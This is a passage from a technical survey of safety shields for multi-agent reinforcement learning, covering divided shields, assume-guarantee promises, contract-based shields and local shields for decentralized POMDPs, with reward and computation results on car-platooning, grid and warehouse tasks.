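| Steps to recharge | No memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralized shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
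| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 |

Without a shield, agents earned a reward of about 83 but broke the safety rules five to seven times per 100 episodes. In this task, dividing the shield reduces the reward substantially, and the loss grows as the agents get less information.

This problem is decidable for the shields that the 2024 paper defines, which use only the current observation. With five actions, such a shield assigns one of 31 nonempty sets of actions to each observation, so there are finitely many shields. A program can check each one by searching for a reachable unsafe state. Trying them all would take far too long in practice, but it would always give an answer. The same is true for shields that use any fixed length of history. The paper nevertheless calls the problem undecidable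 in general, citing Tripakis, Thistle, and earlier work by Pnueli and Rosner on distributed systems, and says that its algorithm must therefore sometimes report failure when a shield may exist. The cited theorems concern controllers that can use arbitrarily long histories, so they don't apply to these shields.

The algorithm's failures have a different cause. It looks for safe actions in every state the centralized shield allows, including states that a divided shield could avoid. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether it is on a platform or a train. On the platform, it may wait or board. On the train, the only safe action is to hold on to a rail, which is not possible on the platform. A shield that permits only waiting is safe, because the agent never boards. But the algorithm also needs an action for the train, and it reports failure because no action is safe in both places.

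Undecidability becomes relevant again if the designer sets no limit on memory, because a search through longer and longer histories may never end.

### Promises between agents

All the methods for dividing a centralized shield must first compute it. Brorholt and colleagues instead compute a separate shield for each agent, using only the variables that the agent observes. Their example is a line of cars in which every car except the first has its own agent. Each agent observes its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two. The gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

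At first this fails because a car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. A collision stops both cars, and the car that was hit can then no longer keep the right distance from the car ahead. So no shield can be computed from the car's local model alone. The cart had a similar problem when its local model left out the gate.

The remedy is to put the agents in a fixed order and let each rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in it. The rearmost car has nothing behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions and guarantees that the car never hits the one ahead. The next car's shield is computed on the assumption that this guarantee holds, and so on toward the front. If every shield meets its own guarantee whenever the earlier ones hold, then all the guarantees hold. The order prevents circular arguments, in which two agents' guarantees each assume the other and neither is established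 independently.

This saves a lot of computation. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralized shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the centralized shield took 78 minutes and the divided one took 3 seconds. For the original gap, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

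In a second example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another. The requirement covers only the last two, which supply the consumers and must never run empty. They cannot guarantee this if the units that supply them run out, so the researchers added a promise that no unit runs empty. Computing the shields took less than a second. The researchers wrote the promises in both examples by hand, and they describe finding good ones as an art.

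Interfaces between levels of supervisors work similarly, but they also guarantee that the whole system can finish its tasks, while the guarantees for shields cover only safety. Reasoning from assumptions to guarantees originated in program verification in the 1970s and 1980s. Research on shields took the idea from there, so this is a parallel development rather than a repetition of the control result.

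Adalat and colleagues remove the fixed order. A *contract* assigns every agent a promise to keep, written in a temporal logic for safety rules, and the promises together must imply the global rule. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Its shield must therefore keep it away from the doors unless the other two have promised to stay on their plates.

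The method checks a contract as a whole, starting with all the states of a model that combines the environment with an automaton for each promise. It repeatedly deletes states in which a promise has been broken, or from which no Cartesian set of joint actions is certain to lead to the remaining states. If the initial state remains, the method chooses a Cartesian set for each remaining state and gives each agent its part.

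A single joint action is already a Cartesian set, so the surviving states are those that a centralized shield for all the promises would keep. There is therefore a largest safe set of states, even though there is no largest set of separate permissions. The circular promises are harmless because the method in effect solves one joint problem for all of them, but this requires a model of the whole system, which the ordered promises were meant to avoid. In this respect it is closer to supervisor localization, which also starts from a joint solution and splits it.

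The method also requires that each agent can determine its own permissions from what it observes, though it need not be able to determine the other agents' permissions. Co-observability involves the same kind of information requirement. The method's requirement is less strict than the 2022 requirement that every agent know the shield's state.

Adalat and colleagues report that three of the six benchmark tasks have no ordinary divided shield, meaning one that permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do, as in the first row of the 0-and-1 table. These tasks still have divisions that give some agent priority, because a contract shield is itself a Cartesian shield for the same global rule. The comparison shows the value of letting agents rely on one another, but not that the contract method is better than other ways of choosing a division.

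In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) let the designer write a shared plan, with steps, branches and loops, that defines which states are safe to enter next. In their simplest example, two agents that observe nothing have to reach their targets without meeting. No shield based only on the current observation can help, because that observation never changes. But if both agents follow a three-step plan and count the steps, each can rely on the other being in the right place.

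Their program turns the plan into a local shield for each agent. Like a supervisor with incomplete observations, the shield stores the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed and updates it after each observation. It permits the actions that are safe in all of these situations and fails if no action is.

The table gives results for agents that choose at random among their permitted actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. The cautious plan mostly keeps agents in place, and the permissive plan allows as much as the method can.

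| Agents | Squares visible in each direction | Reached targets, no shield | Reached targets, cautious plan | Reached targets, permissive plan | Shield failed, permissive plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

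Neither plan led to any collisions, whereas 73% of unshielded runs with two agents and 97% of those with three ended in one. The program's failures arise because it chooses the largest Cartesian set for each situation separately and only then intersects the sets for situations that look alike. The simpler algorithm in the 2024 paper has the same weakness. Choosing the sets jointly, as the SAT-based method does, might prevent some of these failures.

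### Unused tools and new questions

None of these methods uses the older polynomial-time test for co-observability. For two agents and a centralized shield of manageable size, the test would show whether the shield can be divided without loss, even when the agents have different observations. If the shield cannot be divided this way, the test produces runs that a supervisor cannot distinguish, which show the designer what information is missing.

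The older work on communication suggests that a few well-chosen messages may be enough, though the shield papers mostly compare full communication with none. In the 0-and-1 example, all three safe pairs remain available if agent 1 announces its choice before agent 2 chooses. The agents would need such a message only in states where the safe set is not a Cartesian product.

The nonblocking condition would also be useful, because checking it would detect plans under which the agents can no longer reach their targets. The cautious plan above never causes a collision, but two agents that choose at random among the actions it allows reach their targets in only about 5% of runs. Some of these failures are due to the random choices, and a shield that also had to keep the targets reachable could still permit waiting.

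Learning raises questions that the older theory did not cover. Supervisory control normally treats more freedom as better, because the supervisor does not know what the plant's operator will want to do. But extra freedom can hinder learning agents. In the 2022 momentum task with limited observations and a fixed start, agents earned 82.8 with a divided shield and 70.9 with a centralized one.

Melcer and colleagues suggest that divided shields sometimes outperform centralized ones because a divided shield always gives an agent the same permissions for the same observation. Under a centralized shield, an agent's permissions can change because of something it cannot observe, which makes the environment harder to learn. The advantage is not consistent, however, since the two kinds of shield performed about equally well when they repeated the momentum task with different settings in 2024.

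Promises can also simplify training. If they prevent the agents from depending on one another in a cycle, Brorholt and colleagues can train the agents one at a time, each after the agents it depends on. In the line of ten cars, this reduced the average cost to 26,435, from 71,871 for agents that chose randomly among the safe actions. A single learned policy for all the cars was only slightly better than random. The best policy trained without a shield had a lower cost, 16,854, but it drove so close that it risked a crash.

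The clearest addition is Adalat and colleagues' method for choosing among maximal divisions by the team's reward. It addresses Wonham and colleagues' objection that designers rarely know where to look for a good division. Before training, the program builds a library of contracts that pass the safety check. During training, it tries each contract for a block of episodes and records the team's reward. It then favours contracts that have done well recently, while still trying the others occasionally. It changes contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe.

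A division can then be quite restrictive without lowering the best achievable reward. If the agents can observe the whole state, at least one of the best safe policies prescribes a single joint action in each state, and a set containing only one joint action is always Cartesian. Adalat and colleagues prove that if the library contains a contract that permits such a policy, the best reward within the library equals the best safe reward overall. They do not prove that the selection method will find that contract.

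In the experiments, agents with contract shields received more reward than agents with ordinary divided shields, wherever the latter existed, and came close to the reward achieved with a centralized shield and centralized learning. The program considered up to 12,001 contracts for a task and certified up to 390. But the library contained at most two contracts stricter than the global rule in any task, and none in the warehouse task. In the warehouse task, checking all the agents' promises together was enough to make a shield possible without additional promises.
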